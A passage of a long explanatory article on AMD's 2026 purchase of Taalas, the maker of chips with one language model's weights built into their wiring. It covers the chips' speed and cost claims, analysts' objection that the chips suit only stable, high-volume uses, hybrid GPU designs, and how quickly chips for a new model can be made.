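# The flexibility objection to AMD's single-model Taalas chips

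## How a Taalas chip works and what AMD bought

Taalas, a Toronto company founded in 2023, designs chips that each run one AI model and can never run another. On 6 August 2026, the American chipmaker AMD agreed to buy it. That month, Network World quoted analysts who thought such chips would suit only mature, high-volume business uses, since a customer who changes models must also change hardware. Taalas says that a chip built around one model is far faster and cheaper to run, and that the company can have chips for a new model ready in about two months.

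A trained language model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. Llama 3.1 8B, the model on Taalas's first chip, has about eight billion of them. Meta released it in mid-2024 as an open-weight model, which means anyone may download the weights and run them. Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and engineers usually measure inference speed in tokens per second.

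Most inference happens on GPUs, which are programmable chips. A GPU loads a model's weights from memory, and it can load a different model's weights a minute later. Taalas makes fixed-model chips, which have one model's weights built into their circuitry.

### Why a GPU writes slowly

Inference has two stages, prefill and decode. During prefill, the chip processes the user's prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can fetch a weight once and apply it to all of them together. During decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. For every token, it goes through nearly all the weights again and does little more with each than one multiplication and one addition.

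A data-centre GPU can do hundreds of trillions of multiplications a second, so the eight billion needed for one token take very little of its time. Moving the model's weights to the processor takes longer, because they are stored in separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) mounted next to it and must be transferred for each token. Engineers call this bottleneck the memory wall. Penn Engineering's *Scientists and U.S. Foundry Achieve 3D Chip Breakthrough to Accelerate AI* explains that the computing elements run much faster than data can reach them, so the system spends its time waiting.

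Rough numbers show how tightly memory bandwidth limits speed. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B at two bytes per weight, so the model fills 16 gigabytes. According to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, Nvidia's H200 GPU runs it at about 230 tokens per second. At two bytes per weight, that means moving about 3.7 terabytes of weights every second to write a single answer. The same article lists the memory bandwidth of Microsoft's Maia 200, a newer AI chip, as 7 terabytes per second. If it has to read 16 gigabytes for each token, the Maia 200 can write at most about 440 tokens per second for one user, however much arithmetic it can do.

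GPU operators reduce the problem by batching. They fetch each weight once and use it on many users' answers before fetching the next, which keeps the arithmetic units busier but slows each answer. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) describes the resulting tradeoff between quick answers and cheap tokens, since a machine that answers quickly can serve few users.

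HBM consists of DRAM, a dense and cheap kind of memory that is hard to put on the processor itself. Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, explains in *The path to ubiquitous AI*, the post that launched the company's first chip in February 2026, that DRAM and processors need different manufacturing processes. A processor factory can make SRAM, which is thousands of times quicker to reach than DRAM on another chip but takes up much more room. Three of Taalas's rivals, Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova, rely heavily on SRAM despite its size. Cerebras even makes one giant chip out of an entire silicon wafer.

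### Weights in the wiring

Taalas gets around this obstacle by using memory that can't be rewritten. A factory builds a chip in layers, shining light through a mask, or stencil, to form each layer's pattern. A full set of masks costs millions of dollars on an advanced process, so designers check their work extensively before tape-out, when they send the finished design to the factory. Several of the layers are metal wiring. In a mask ROM, the read-only memory used in old game cartridges, the wiring pattern encodes the data, with a connection at a given spot representing one value and a gap representing another. Taalas stores a model's weights this way, among the circuits that do the multiplying.

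Bajic told The Next Platform that a single transistor both stores four bits of a weight and performs the multiplication that goes with it. Taalas keeps the circuit secret (Bajic called it "just a clever trick that we don't want to broadcast"), so outsiders can't verify this, but the published transistor count is consistent with it. At one transistor per weight, Llama's eight billion weights would use eight billion of the first chip's 53 billion transistors. A standard SRAM cell uses six transistors per bit, so storing the same weights in SRAM at four bits each would take about 190 billion transistors, more than three times the chip's total, without counting those needed for the arithmetic.

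In rough outline, the chip decodes by turning the latest token into a list of numbers and feeding it to the circuits that hold the first of the model's 32 layers. Each weight multiplies the number that reaches it, the circuits add up the products, and the sums go on to the next layer. After the last layer, the chip picks a token, adds it to the answer and sends it back to the start. The weights stay in place, so the chip moves thousands of intermediate results at each step rather than billions of weights.

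Some data has to change while the chip is running. A language model stores intermediate values for every token so far to avoid recomputing them. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the conversation, and Taalas puts it in a block of SRAM beside the read-only part of the chip. The same SRAM holds adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a model without altering the original ones.

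Because the weights are on the chip, Taalas doesn't need most of the expensive hardware around a modern AI processor. Bajic says Taalas does without HBM, advanced packaging, liquid cooling and high-speed links to other chips. The company expects its cost and power savings to come as much from leaving these out as from the circuit itself.

Once the factory has printed the weights, nobody can load a different model onto the chip. A business that wants a different model needs new silicon, though Taalas says only two of the chip's mask layers have to change. ServeTheHome's *AMD to Acquire Taalas for Model Specific AI Inference Chips* says that a data centre operator has to replace the chips in a rack to change the model it runs.

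Size is another, less discussed constraint. The first chip holds eight billion weights and already covers close to the largest area that a factory can print in one exposure. Taalas expects its next generation, HC2, to hold 20 billion per chip, so a model with a trillion weights would still need 50 chips, each with a different design because it would hold a different part of the model. ServeTheHome worries that if a model needs ten different chips and the tenth comes back from the factory with a fault, the nine finished batches will have to wait for it.

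### The first chip and its speed

In February 2026 Taalas showed the HC1, a chip it calls a technology demonstrator. It runs Llama 3.1 8B. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes it on a 6-nanometre process, and it measures 815 square millimetres. According to Bajic, a card with one HC1 draws about 200 watts, and a server with ten cards draws 2,500 watts. Taalas's main claim is that the chip generates about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user.

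No HBM could supply weights fast enough for that speed. Even at four bits per weight, 17,000 tokens per second would require fetching 68 terabytes of weights every second, nearly ten times what the Maia 200's memory delivers. So the speed, if real, is good evidence that the design works as Taalas says.

The speed seems to be real, at least for short exchanges. Taalas put a public chatbot running on the HC1 online. heise online got almost 16,000 tokens per second from it, and CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) reports 15,000 to 16,000 on ordinary questions. Asked for a 100-page book about the meaning of life, the chatbot returned only a 14-chapter outline, in 0.064 seconds. These rates come from the demonstration's own display, but an error large enough to matter would be easy to notice, because an H200 at 230 tokens per second would need more than four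 seconds for the same outline.

The comparisons with rivals need more care, partly because the figures come from different sources. On its product page, Taalas credits its own laboratory for the HC1 and Nvidia B200 figures, and the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis for those of Groq, SambaNova and Cerebras. It labels the figure for the H200, the B200's predecessor, "Nvidia Baseline", which heise online takes to mean Nvidia's own data. All the figures are for Llama 3.1 8B, with a prompt and an answer of about a thousand tokens each.

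| System | Tokens per second per user | Source of the figure | HC1 at 17,000, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 230 | Nvidia, according to heise online | about 74 |
| Groq | 609 | Artificial Analysis | 28 |
| SambaNova | 916 | Artificial Analysis | 19 |
| Cerebras | 1,936 | Artificial Analysis | 9 |

Published figures for the chip's speed advantage differ mostly because they use different rivals as the baseline. Bajic's "nearly 10X faster than the current state of the art" compares it with Cerebras, the fastest of the others. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) repeats Taalas's claim of 73 times the speed of the H200. Another published figure, 48 times Nvidia, implies a competitor running at about 350 tokens per second. The H200 is slower than that, so the competitor is probably the B200.

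All of these ratios compare speed for one user, not total throughput. A GPU that gives one person 230 tokens per second can serve many other people at the same time by batching, so a single HC1 does not replace 73 H200s. The number it does replace can't be worked out from the per-user figures, because it depends on how much the GPU's operator is willing to slow each user down.

The claims about cost and power are even less precise. Bajic writes that the HC1 costs 20 times less to build and uses a tenth of the power, without naming the machine he is comparing it with. CNX Software takes it to be Cerebras's, heise online takes it to be conventional GPU inference, and SiliconANGLE applies the power figure to the H200. The wattages do not obviously settle the question, since heise online gives 15 kilowatts for Cerebras's wafer-sized chip, which is 75 times the draw of one HC1 card and six times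 that of a ten-card server. A tenth may well be right for some pairing of machines and workloads, but a buyer could not use the figure for planning without knowing which.

There are two more reasons to be cautious about the HC1 as evidence. It stores its weights at reduced precision, a mix of three and six bits, and Bajic concedes that its answers are somewhat worse than those of the same model on a GPU. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, is also small and old, and heise online notes that a compressed version will run, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist's computer. The demonstration shows that the circuit works, but it is much weaker evidence about frontier models spread over dozens of chips, which account for most of the money in inference.

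### The acquisition

Taalas's founders, Ljubisa Bajic, Lejla Bajic and Drago Ignjatovic, had all been engineers at AMD. They came to Taalas from Tenstorrent, an AI chip firm that Ljubisa Bajic had also founded. When the HC1 appeared, Taalas had about 25 employees and had spent only $30 million on development. It had filed at least 14 patents, by The Next Platform's count, and had raised about $219 million from investors, according to Harold's *AMD buys Taalas and a very different idea about AI inference*.

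When AMD (2026) announced the purchase on 6 August, it gave no price and said the deal was subject to regulatory approval. 박 (2026), in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*, a report for the Korean outlet iNews24, writes that AMD announced the completion on 17 November. Citing AMD's quarterly report, 박 puts the price at about $2.9 billion in cash and stock, of which up to about $1.4 billion depends on certain conditions. Webrazzi's *AMD, yapay zeka çipi girişimi Taalas'ı yaklaşık 2,9 milyar dolara satın aldı* (2026) gives the same total.

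Even the unconditional part of the price, roughly $1.5 billion, is about seven times what investors had put into Taalas, whose only public chip was a demonstrator. AMD was also buying when demand for AI technology was high. Nvidia had agreed the previous December to license Groq's inference technology, a deal press reports valued at $20 billion, and SiliconANGLE counts Taalas as AMD's third AI acquisition in nine months.

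The product plans that iNews24 reported when the deal closed were unchanged from August. AMD will bring the technology into its accelerator roadmap and build systems that combine it with Instinct GPUs, but the report gives no product name or shipping date for either. Harold suspects that the HC1 matters fairly little to AMD, and that "the real prize may be the process" of turning a trained model into silicon in about two months. If so, most of what AMD paid for is a capability that Taalas had shown publicly with one small model.

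## What the analysts objected to

The analysts in Network World's August article saw a place for fixed-model chips only in mature, high-volume inference. They were thinking about what happens after a business buys one. *В AMD намерены ускорить и удешевить логические выводы*, a short news report from the Russian computing publisher Открытые системы (10 August 2026), gives the same view in more detail. It doesn't name its analysts, who may or may not be the ones Network World quoted.

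A company that buys a Taalas chip buys the hardware and the model together, and the analysts doubted that many customers would want to. They also saw an accounting problem. Companies depreciate hardware, which means they spread its cost over the years they expect to use it. The analysts argued that a fixed-model chip and its model are one asset, whose useful life is shortened because the model becomes obsolete early. If a company plans on five years of use and gets one, the chip has cost five times as much per year as the company budgeted.

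The analysts also expected trouble for companies that run several AI workloads, because each would need its own hardware. This would be a problem even if no model ever changed. Suppose a company has five workloads on five models, and each needs ten machines at its busiest hour, but together they never need more than 25 at once. The company could buy 25 GPU machines and move them between models as demand shifts, but it would need 50 fixed-model machines of the same capacity. The analysts probably overstate how often this would happen, because only separate models need separate chips, and one general language model can answer customers, summarise documents and sort emails with the same weights and different prompts.

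Открытые системы points out that the two-layer change Taalas advertises helps only with chips that haven't left the factory. A customer with last year's chips would still have to buy new ones, paying capital costs for what used to be a software update. The analysts expected such customers to plan hardware replacements in cycles of weeks or months and to keep GPUs for any workload that changes often.

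The analysts conceded that the chips suit some work, such as customer service automation, fraud detection and industrial computer vision. But they expected these uses to make up a small part of corporate AI, and most businesses to keep preferring GPUs.

The analysts were giving informed opinions about a product that nobody could yet buy. They could draw on experience of how companies buy and replace hardware, but they had no list price or contract terms, and the only chip they could look at was the HC1. It isn't certain that AMD will sell the kind of chip they were criticising. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* suggests that the team is more likely to fit chips to particular customers' workloads, and in late November LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026) still described AMD's plans for combining the technology with its other products as unknown.

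### The steps of the argument

Written out in full, the objection runs roughly like this:

1. Businesses often change the models they use.
2. A fixed-model chip can't run the new model.
3. So the chip loses its value when its owner changes models.
4. A chip with a short life is worth buying only if it saves enough money before then, which takes heavy, steady use.
5. So only a buyer with a stable model and heavy, steady use should want one.

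Step 2, a claim about engineering, is the most secure of the five. However, XPU.pub, a site that covers processors, credits the design with "limited adaptability", and an adapter may sometimes let an owner delay replacing the chip.

Step 1 is a claim about the market, where it is easy to confuse how often models are released with how often businesses replace them. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) argues against the chips partly on the grounds that leading models ship every few months. The replacement rate matters to a chip's owner, and it can differ widely from the release rate. ServeTheHome give the example of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight OpenAI models that many people adopted and still use, although newer models of similar size are well ahead of them. ServeTheHome give no usage figures, and two popular models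 can't establish how businesses behave in general, but they do show that a model can stay in use after better ones are released.

Step 3 depends on the market as well as on the two steps before it. When a business drops a model, its chip still runs that model as well as before. The chip becomes worthless only if nobody else wants the model and the owner has no less demanding use for it. A company with one use for one model faces a high risk of this. The risk is much lower for a cloud provider that rents the same chip to a thousand customers, because they are unlikely to all leave at once.

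Step 4 treats the chip only as a way to save money on work that a GPU could do, which leaves out buyers who want speed. If a product only works with near-instant answers, its owner can weigh the product's revenue against the chip's price, and may be content to throw the chip away after a year. AMD and Taalas rely heavily on speed in their own case for the chip. The analysts' conclusion is stronger for ordinary enterprise software, where a user reading a reply gains little from getting it in a hundredth of a second.

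### What would count as mature and high-volume

The analysts' conclusion depends mostly on the terms "mature" and "high-volume", which are vague enough to fit almost any outcome. Testing the conclusion would require definitions that a particular business could meet or fail to meet.

A use counts as mature here if the business can expect to keep the same weights in service until the chip has paid for itself. The use's age and the reliability of its software matter only as evidence of that. Part of the model's remaining life passes between Taalas receiving the weights and working chips entering service, so the chip's useful life is only what is left after that.

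A use is high-volume if demand for that one model keeps the chips busy enough to pay for themselves within that useful life. The demand can come from everyone who shares the chips, so it needn't all belong to one company. If the savings grow in proportion to the work done, a single condition covers both definitions:

useful life × average load > payback time at full load

Average load here means the share of the chip's capacity that customers use. Suppose, hypothetically, that a chip would pay for itself in three months at full load. At a quarter of full load, it would take twelve months. With a two-month turnaround, the buyer must expect to keep the model for at least fourteen months after sending Taalas the weights. For a buyer with twice the traffic, eight months would be enough. So neither word has a fixed threshold, and a heavily used model can be worth putting on a chip even if its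 owner expects to replace it fairly soon.

At 17,000 tokens per second, an HC1 running continuously would generate about 1.5 billion tokens a day. A company whose chatbot holds 100,000 customer conversations daily, with ten 150-token replies in each, would use 150 million, about a tenth of that capacity. Processing the customers' messages would take up some more of the chip's time, but probably not enough to fill it. Very few businesses could keep even one chip busy on their own with a model this small, and a server holds ten.

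A larger model would be slower and do more work for each token, so its chips would reach capacity with less traffic. But the buyer would have to start with more chips. A model spread over 50 chips can't run without all 50, so the buyer pays for the whole set however light the traffic is.

Taalas also needs to sell a minimum number of chips for each model to recover what it spends on new masks and testing. A thousand companies using the same open-weight model could share these costs, but a company with its own model would have to pay them alone, however stable the model was.

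The analysts' three examples fit these definitions unevenly. Customer service fits best, since many companies can use the same general model and put their own product details in the prompt. Fraud detection has the volume, but banks retrain their models as fraudsters change their methods, so the weights may not stay the same for long. In industrial vision, a factory may use one inspection model for years, but a single production line uses little of such a fast chip's capacity, and the factory next door inspects different parts with a different model. An application needs both stability and volume for the same set of weights, and that combination is harder to find than an industry with one or the other.

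### Useless, niche or risky

People who make the flexibility objection tend to conflate three conclusions: that the chips are useless to most enterprises, that they are a niche product, and that they are a risky purchase. Each could be true without the others, and different evidence would count against each.

The analysts' boldest claim is that most enterprises have no use for the chips, and their reasoning doesn't quite support it. They expected the chips to serve a small share of corporate AI systems, but those systems could be spread across many companies. A bank with thirty AI systems might run 29 on GPUs and still be a customer for fixed-model chips because of the one that remains. Judging by the volume figures, few enterprises should own chips like the HC1. Smaller customers could still rent them, because a cloud provider can pool the traffic of many customers, who don't need to know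 what hardware they are using.

Most independent commentators conclude that the chips suit a niche. On the day AMD announced the deal, ServeTheHome judged them most attractive for stable, high-volume inference. It notes that AMD considers this the fastest-growing part of the AI market but, unlike the analysts, leaves open whether single-model chips can win enough of the work to matter. AnySilicon, a semiconductor industry site, also sees the chips as suited to models that stay stable for long periods at extremely high volumes, but it is more hopeful. It compares the design to a structured ASIC, a chip on which most layers are standard and the maker customises only a few for each job, and thinks model-specific chips could similarly become a new category.

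The analysts' restriction is close to how people described Taalas's target market before AMD was involved. In April 2026, Peddie wrote in *Taalas bets on hard‑wired models to beat GPUs at inference* that the company was pursuing "stable, high-volume models". In the August announcement, AMD spoke of "real-time, high-volume applications", without the reference to stability.

AMD had itself recently argued for flexibility. At a Barclays technology conference in December 2025, AMD (2025) told investors that Google's TPU, an AI chip developed with Broadcom, supported too narrow a range of workloads. AMD said "Customer wanted flexibility, overall," and expected general-purpose GPUs to keep most of the market. A TPU can at least load a new model, so if its limits put off most customers, a chip that can never change models should put off more. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, was still predicting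 a GPU majority in July 2026, according to 권 (2026), in *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격*. AMD sells GPUs and had an obvious interest in predicting this, but its position is consistent with having bought Taalas to serve a minority of the market. On the niche claim, AMD and its critics disagree mainly about how big that minority is.

How risky the chips are to buy depends on the buyer and what it is buying. Nexithon Technologies focuses on AMD, which it says paid for "silicon that starts aging the day it works". Harold thinks AMD is better placed than Taalas was as an independent company. Taalas had to pick the right model, get the chip built, find enough customers and hope that the model still mattered when the chips arrived. AMD can sell Instinct GPUs to customers whose needs keep changing, and save the fixed-model chips for models that seem stable and valuable enough. One bad choice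 of model would lose AMD some money, but it might have put Taalas out of business.

AMD's wide product range spreads the manufacturer's risk but not the customer's. A business that buys a rack of fixed-model chips is committed to one model. If that model turns out to be the wrong choice, AMD's other products can help only as replacements, which the business would have to buy. The customer could avoid this risk if AMD or a cloud provider kept ownership of the chips and charged by the token. The customer could then leave when a better model came along, and the owner would be left with the old chips.

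## The case AMD and Taalas make for fixed-model chips

Taalas's case starts with speed. In the post that launched the HC1, Bajic says slow answers and high cost are the two things holding AI back. A coding assistant can take minutes to answer, and the programmer loses concentration while waiting. Agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task in many steps, benefit even more from speed because no human has to read each answer before the next step begins.

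Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, one after another, and writes 500 tokens at each. The writing takes 109 seconds on the H200, at 230 tokens per second, and about 1.5 seconds on the HC1, at 17,000 tokens per second. Harold says people can only read a chat reply so fast, but between machines "task speed becomes money". The advantage shrinks when the agent has to wait for anything else. If each step also includes a one-second wait for a website or database, the job takes 159 seconds on the H200 and 51.5 on the HC1, so the HC1 finishes only three times as fast even though it writes 74 times as fast.

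An agent doing serious work would usually need a better model than Llama 3.1 8B. Bajic says Taalas released it so developers could find out what near-instant answers are good for. The post says many kinds of application that used to be impractical will become possible, but it names none that already has customers.

In the post, Bajic also compares today's data centres to ENIAC, the room-sized vacuum-tube computer of the 1940s, and expects something simpler and cheaper to replace them. He argues that specialisation has always been the surest way to achieve efficiency, and that inference matters enough to justify a separate chip for every model. ENIAC is an awkward example for Taalas, because the transistor computers that replaced it were general-purpose machines.

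### Why a customer might accept one model

The post addresses the flexibility objection only briefly, by mentioning the two-month turnaround and adapters, and otherwise relies on speed and cost. The Next Platform, which interviewed Bajic and Taalas's vice president of products, Paresh Kharya, gives a fuller answer. Kharya said that training a model costs 100 times as much as having Taalas turn it into chips in reasonable volume. The article adds that major releases are becoming less frequent and that people get attached to the models they use, as OpenAI found when it moved customers to GPT-5.

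The customers' attachment is real, but it proves little, because the company that runs a model decides when to retire it, and OpenAI moved those customers anyway. The claim that releases are slowing is also disputed. The Next Web's *'No one-size-fits-all'*, a report on the AMD deal, says new models arrive almost monthly.

Kharya's ratio is a better argument, at least for a company that paid for the training. A lab that spent $1 billion on a model could have it made into chips for about $10 million, a small addition to what it has already spent. A business that downloads an open-weight model for free has no training bill to weigh the chips against. The ratio also can't hold for very large orders. The Next Platform imagines a customer ordering a few hundred thousand chips or more, but at $10 million for 200,000 chips, each would cost $50, which is implausibly little for silicon of this size.

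So the best customer for a fixed-model chip may be the company that made the model, because it knows its own release plans and can see how much traffic the model gets. The Next Web expects the buyers to be large model labs and inference providers, and quotes The Register's warning to anyone else: "You better really love that model." The analysts were mostly worried about ordinary enterprises, which this version of the case largely sets aside. But it still needs a lab that wants the chips. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have signed gigawatt-scale deals with AMD, but those are for programmable GPUs.

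### AMD's argument

AMD had accepted much of the objection before its December 2025 remarks about Google's TPU. At its AI event in June 2025, AMD (2025) forecast that inference would grow by more than 80% a year, with GPUs taking "the vast majority" of the market. Su gave the same reason as the analysts, that models and algorithms change quickly. Su also said that no single architecture was right for every use, and repeated the point in July 2026, weeks before the Taalas deal.

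In the August announcement by AMD (2026), Vamsi Boppana, who runs AMD's AI group, placed Taalas in a range of products that "gives customers the flexibility to deploy the right compute solutions". When the deal closed in November, according to 박, Boppana said that inference was evolving rapidly and that customers needed a variety of hardware suited to their own work.

Rapid change by itself is a reason to avoid a fixed-model chip. Boppana's argument works only if the customer gets its flexibility from the whole system, with GPUs to handle the changes. Harold thinks this could matter a great deal to the largest cloud companies. They may hesitate over a chip that runs one model, but be comfortable with an AMD system that keeps most work on programmable hardware and runs one important, stable part of it on a dedicated chip.

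### One request through a combined system

AMD hasn't said which chip would do what in its planned systems, and its August announcement doesn't mention prefill or decode. Most likely, GPUs would handle prefill and any work that changes often, while the fixed chips would handle decode. Two weeks earlier, AMD had announced a similar system with Cerebras, in which racks of Instinct GPUs supply high throughput and Cerebras's wafer-sized chips generate the tokens (AMD, 2026). The companies expected to offer it through Cerebras's cloud service in the second half of 2026. Futurum also sees Taalas's chips handling decode, in what it calls the "frozen, high-volume decode path".

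Suppose a retailer runs its support assistant on Llama 3.1 8B in a GPU-plus-Taalas system. A customer sends a question, which comes to 2,000 tokens with the attached product details. Scheduling software first checks which model the request needs, because the Taalas chips can only serve requests for Llama. It then passes the prompt to a GPU, which has its own copy of the weights. Prefill takes about 16 trillion multiplications, which the GPU finishes in less than a tenth of a second.

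During prefill, the GPU builds a KV cache for the prompt, which the fixed chip needs to generate the answer. Llama 3.1 8B stores about 128 kilobytes per token at two bytes per value, or roughly 260 megabytes for this prompt. A link carrying 50 gigabytes per second would copy the cache in about five milliseconds. The fixed chip then generates a 500-token answer in 30 milliseconds. If the customer replies, the GPU processes the new message and sends only the additions to the cache.

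Copying the cache works properly only if both chips run the same version of the model. The HC1 uses reduced-precision weights, so a GPU running the original Llama would produce a slightly different cache. Taalas's next generation uses standard 4-bit floating-point numbers, and AMD already runs models on its MI355X GPU in a 4-bit floating-point format, so the versions on the two chips should be easier to match.

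Memory is a harder limit. If the HC1 used one transistor for each weight and all the rest for SRAM, it could hold the cache for about 7,000 tokens at two bytes per value, shared among everyone using the chip at once. The true figure must be lower because the chip needs transistors for other things. Smaller cache entries would help, but a system meant for long documents or large codebases would need many more chips or somewhere else to keep the cache.

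If the retailer changes models, the GPUs can load the new one in minutes and take over decode as well, so the assistant gets slower but stays up. This is better than owning only fixed chips, but the fixed chips can't help with the new model because one model can't use another's cache.

The operator may also be short of GPUs. Suppose the whole job would take 100 GPUs, 30 for prefill and 70 for decode, and the operator bought 30 GPUs and used fixed chips for decode. When it changes models, it needs 70 more GPUs. It can rent them or keep using the old model until new fixed chips arrive. Keeping 70 spare GPUs from the start would avoid the shortage, but then the fixed chips would not reduce its spending on GPUs. The Cerebras system largely avoids this problem because its chips can load the new model too. Pairing fixed chips with GPUs protects the retailer's service, but the fixed chips go out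 of date just as fast as they would alone.

### Fixing only the experts

Other proposals would put less of the work on fixed hardware. Harold reports one from Yao Jinxin, a Chinese industry commentator, for mixture-of-experts models, a design common among large models. Most of the weights in such a model belong to groups called experts, and each layer uses only a few experts for each token. Yao suggests building only the experts into fixed chips. A GPU or similar chip would handle the KV cache, attention (the step that relates each token to the ones before it) and anything else that changes as the model runs. Harold expects the eventual split to be different but thinks the principle is sound.

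The clearest benefit is that the KV cache could stay in the GPU's HBM, which has room for long conversations. The proposal does much less to prevent obsolescence. About 97% of the 671 billion weights in DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, belong to experts. Fixing only the experts would therefore fix nearly the whole model, on about 33 chips at the density Taalas plans for HC2. Developers train the experts together with the rest of the model, so a new version will usually need new experts too.

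Constant traffic between the chips would also slow the system down. DeepSeek R1 has 58 layers with experts, and at each one a token's data would have to travel from the GPU to a fixed chip and back, for a total of 116 trips per token. At 17,000 tokens per second, a chip has 59 microseconds for each token, or about half a microsecond per trip even if the arithmetic took no time. Links between separate cards are generally slower than that. At two microseconds per trip, the system could generate at most 4,300 tokens per second for one user, which would still be very fast by GPU standards.

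To do much better, AMD would probably have to put the GPU and the fixed chips in one package. It has the expertise, but the system would then need advanced packaging and HBM, which Taalas was pleased to avoid. Neither company has announced such a product.

### A fixed chip that drafts

A fixed chip could also run the small model used in speculative decoding, a technique engineers already use on GPUs. vLLM's *EAGLE3 Speculative Decoding on AMD Instinct GPUs* (2026), a guide from an open-source project for running models, explains the method. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and a larger model checks them all in one pass, keeping those it would have produced itself. This saves time for the same reason that prefill is efficient. The idea of using a Taalas chip for the drafting comes from a February 2026 forum discussion of Bajic's post, *The path to ubiquitous AI (17k tokens/sec)*.

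How much would a very fast drafter help? Suppose the large model accepts each proposed token with a probability of 0.8 and the drafter offers five at a time. The large model stops at the first token it rejects and supplies its own, or adds one more if it accepts all five. On average, each pass then produces

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ + 0.8⁵ ≈ 3.7 tokens

If drafting on the GPU makes each round a quarter longer, the large model writes about three times as fast as it would alone. A drafter that took no time would raise that to 3.7 times, so most of the benefit is already available without buying a drafting chip. Longer drafts would add a little, but at this acceptance rate the speedup can never exceed five times, however fast the chip is.

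The small model would need to share the large model's token vocabulary and predict its choices well. The best current drafters predict well because they are built for a particular large model. In June 2026, when AMD tuned its GPUs for MiniMax-M3, a model from the Chinese developer MiniMax, the largest improvement came from EAGLE3 with a drafter built for that model. vLLM credits EAGLE3 with high acceptance rates, but an EAGLE3 drafter works from the large model's internal features, so one etched into a chip would be out of date as soon as the large model changed. An ordinary small model like Llama 3.1 8B could draft for several larger models that share its vocabulary, though they would probably reject more of its guesses.

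Drafting copes better with change than the other proposals. The large model checks every token, so an out-of-date drafter slows the system down without making the answers worse. An owner could update the large model on the GPUs and keep the old drafting chip as long as enough of the chip's predictions were right. For now the idea is a forum suggestion, and AMD hasn't said it plans to build anything like it.

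### What AMD may have wanted

Like Harold, Futurum thinks AMD mainly wanted the fast design process, along with a team that already knows its architecture. It calls the inference product "the cover story" and "would not assume the HC1 line continues in its current form". It bases its picture of what comes next on AMD's work with Meta. The two companies designed a version of the MI450 around Meta's workloads but kept it a GPU. Taalas's engineers could decide which of a customer's operations should stay programmable and which AMD should fix in hardware. The result might be a fully fixed chip or a GPU with one quadrant tailored to the customer.

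Ten days before the acquisition, Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, introduced AI agents that automate much of the design process, and AMD said it was evaluating them. Futurum also thinks AMD could combine these tools with Taalas's method to produce chips for individual customers on a schedule closer to that of model releases.

The evidence for this reading is circumstantial and rests mostly on the founders' careers and the timing of the two announcements. Futurum had been predicting a boom in specialised chip designs for months, and the deal fits that prediction well. Still, AMD's promise to bring Taalas's technology into its accelerator roadmap is at least as consistent with a partly fixed GPU as with a separate card.

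A partly fixed GPU would weaken the flexibility objection considerably. If a quarter of the chip were fixed to one model and the owner switched models, the remaining three quarters would still be useful. But the owner would also get less from the fixed part while still using the original model. At HC2's planned density, a quarter of a chip the size of the HC1 would hold about five billion weights, enough for a small drafting model but less than 1% of DeepSeek R1.

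## How long a chip for a new model takes to make

Taalas says it can have a new model in hardware in two months, and any longer wait would shorten the chip's useful life. Two months would be quick for the industry. Cherney, who interviewed Bajic for Reuters in February 2026, writes that fabrication alone takes roughly six months for an AI processor such as Nvidia's Blackwell.

### Two layers out of a hundred

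A factory forms a chip's transistors first and adds the metal wiring on top. Taalas's chip has roughly 100 layers, according to Cherney. The two custom layers are both wiring, and the rest are the same on every chip of a generation.

Because the shared layers don't depend on the model, TSMC can process wafers up to the first custom layer and store them. When a model arrives, Taalas orders two new masks, and the factory finishes the stored wafers. As a rule of thumb, a factory needs a day to a day and a half per layer, so 100 layers take 14 to 21 weeks. Doing 80 of them in advance would save 11 to 17 weeks.

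Makers of structured ASICs have long worked this way. Tekmos, which designs custom chips, says that starting wafers before a design is finished saves it about five weeks, and that a revision usually needs only two masks. In *Six Generations of ViArray Rad-Hard Structured ASICs*, Teifel, Flores and colleagues describe ten years of such chips at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, which made them in small numbers for government use. They credit the approach with faster iteration and lower costs. Sandia used a 0.35-micron process, which is decades older than TSMC's 6-nanometre one and has far fewer layers, so its experience supports the principle but can't confirm Taalas's schedule. If anything, the saving should be larger on a modern process, because the factory can make more layers in advance.

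According to ServeTheHome, the two masks set both the model's weights and the dimensions of its matrices, the grids in which the weights are arranged. So a model with matrices of different dimensions can go on the same base if it fits.

Changing anything in the other layers, such as the HC1's 3-bit number format, requires Taalas to design a new base. Bajic explains that the industry had no standard low-precision format when Taalas began the design, and switching to one takes a new generation of chip, HC2. A model that needed an operation missing from the base circuits would presumably have to wait for a new generation too.

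The number of wafers in storage also limits how large a quick order can be. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 63 chips the size of the HC1, and about 28 of them will work if there is an average of one fatal defect in every ten square centimetres. An order of 200,000 chips, at the low end of what The Next Platform imagines, would therefore use about 7,000 part-built wafers. If TSMC had fewer in storage, it would have to make the rest from bare silicon. Holding a large stock isn't very risky for Taalas, because the same wafers suit any model that fits the base, but Taalas has to pay for most of the manufacturing before it has a customer.

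### From weights to working chips

Neither Bajic nor The Next Platform breaks the two months down by stage. The stage durations here are rough estimates based on general industry practice, and Taalas may be faster or slower.

Engineers start by converting the model. They round its weights to the chip's number format, which usually makes the answers slightly worse, and test how much quality the model has lost. If it has lost too much, they change the rounding or train the model a little more. Software then turns the weights into a wiring pattern. Futurum describes the process from trained weights to finished tape-out as automated. Conversion might take a week for a model that resembles earlier ones and a month for one that rounds badly.

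Conversion is also the last cheap opportunity to catch a mistake. Before ordering any masks, Taalas can run the rounded model on GPUs and let customers check whether they like its answers.

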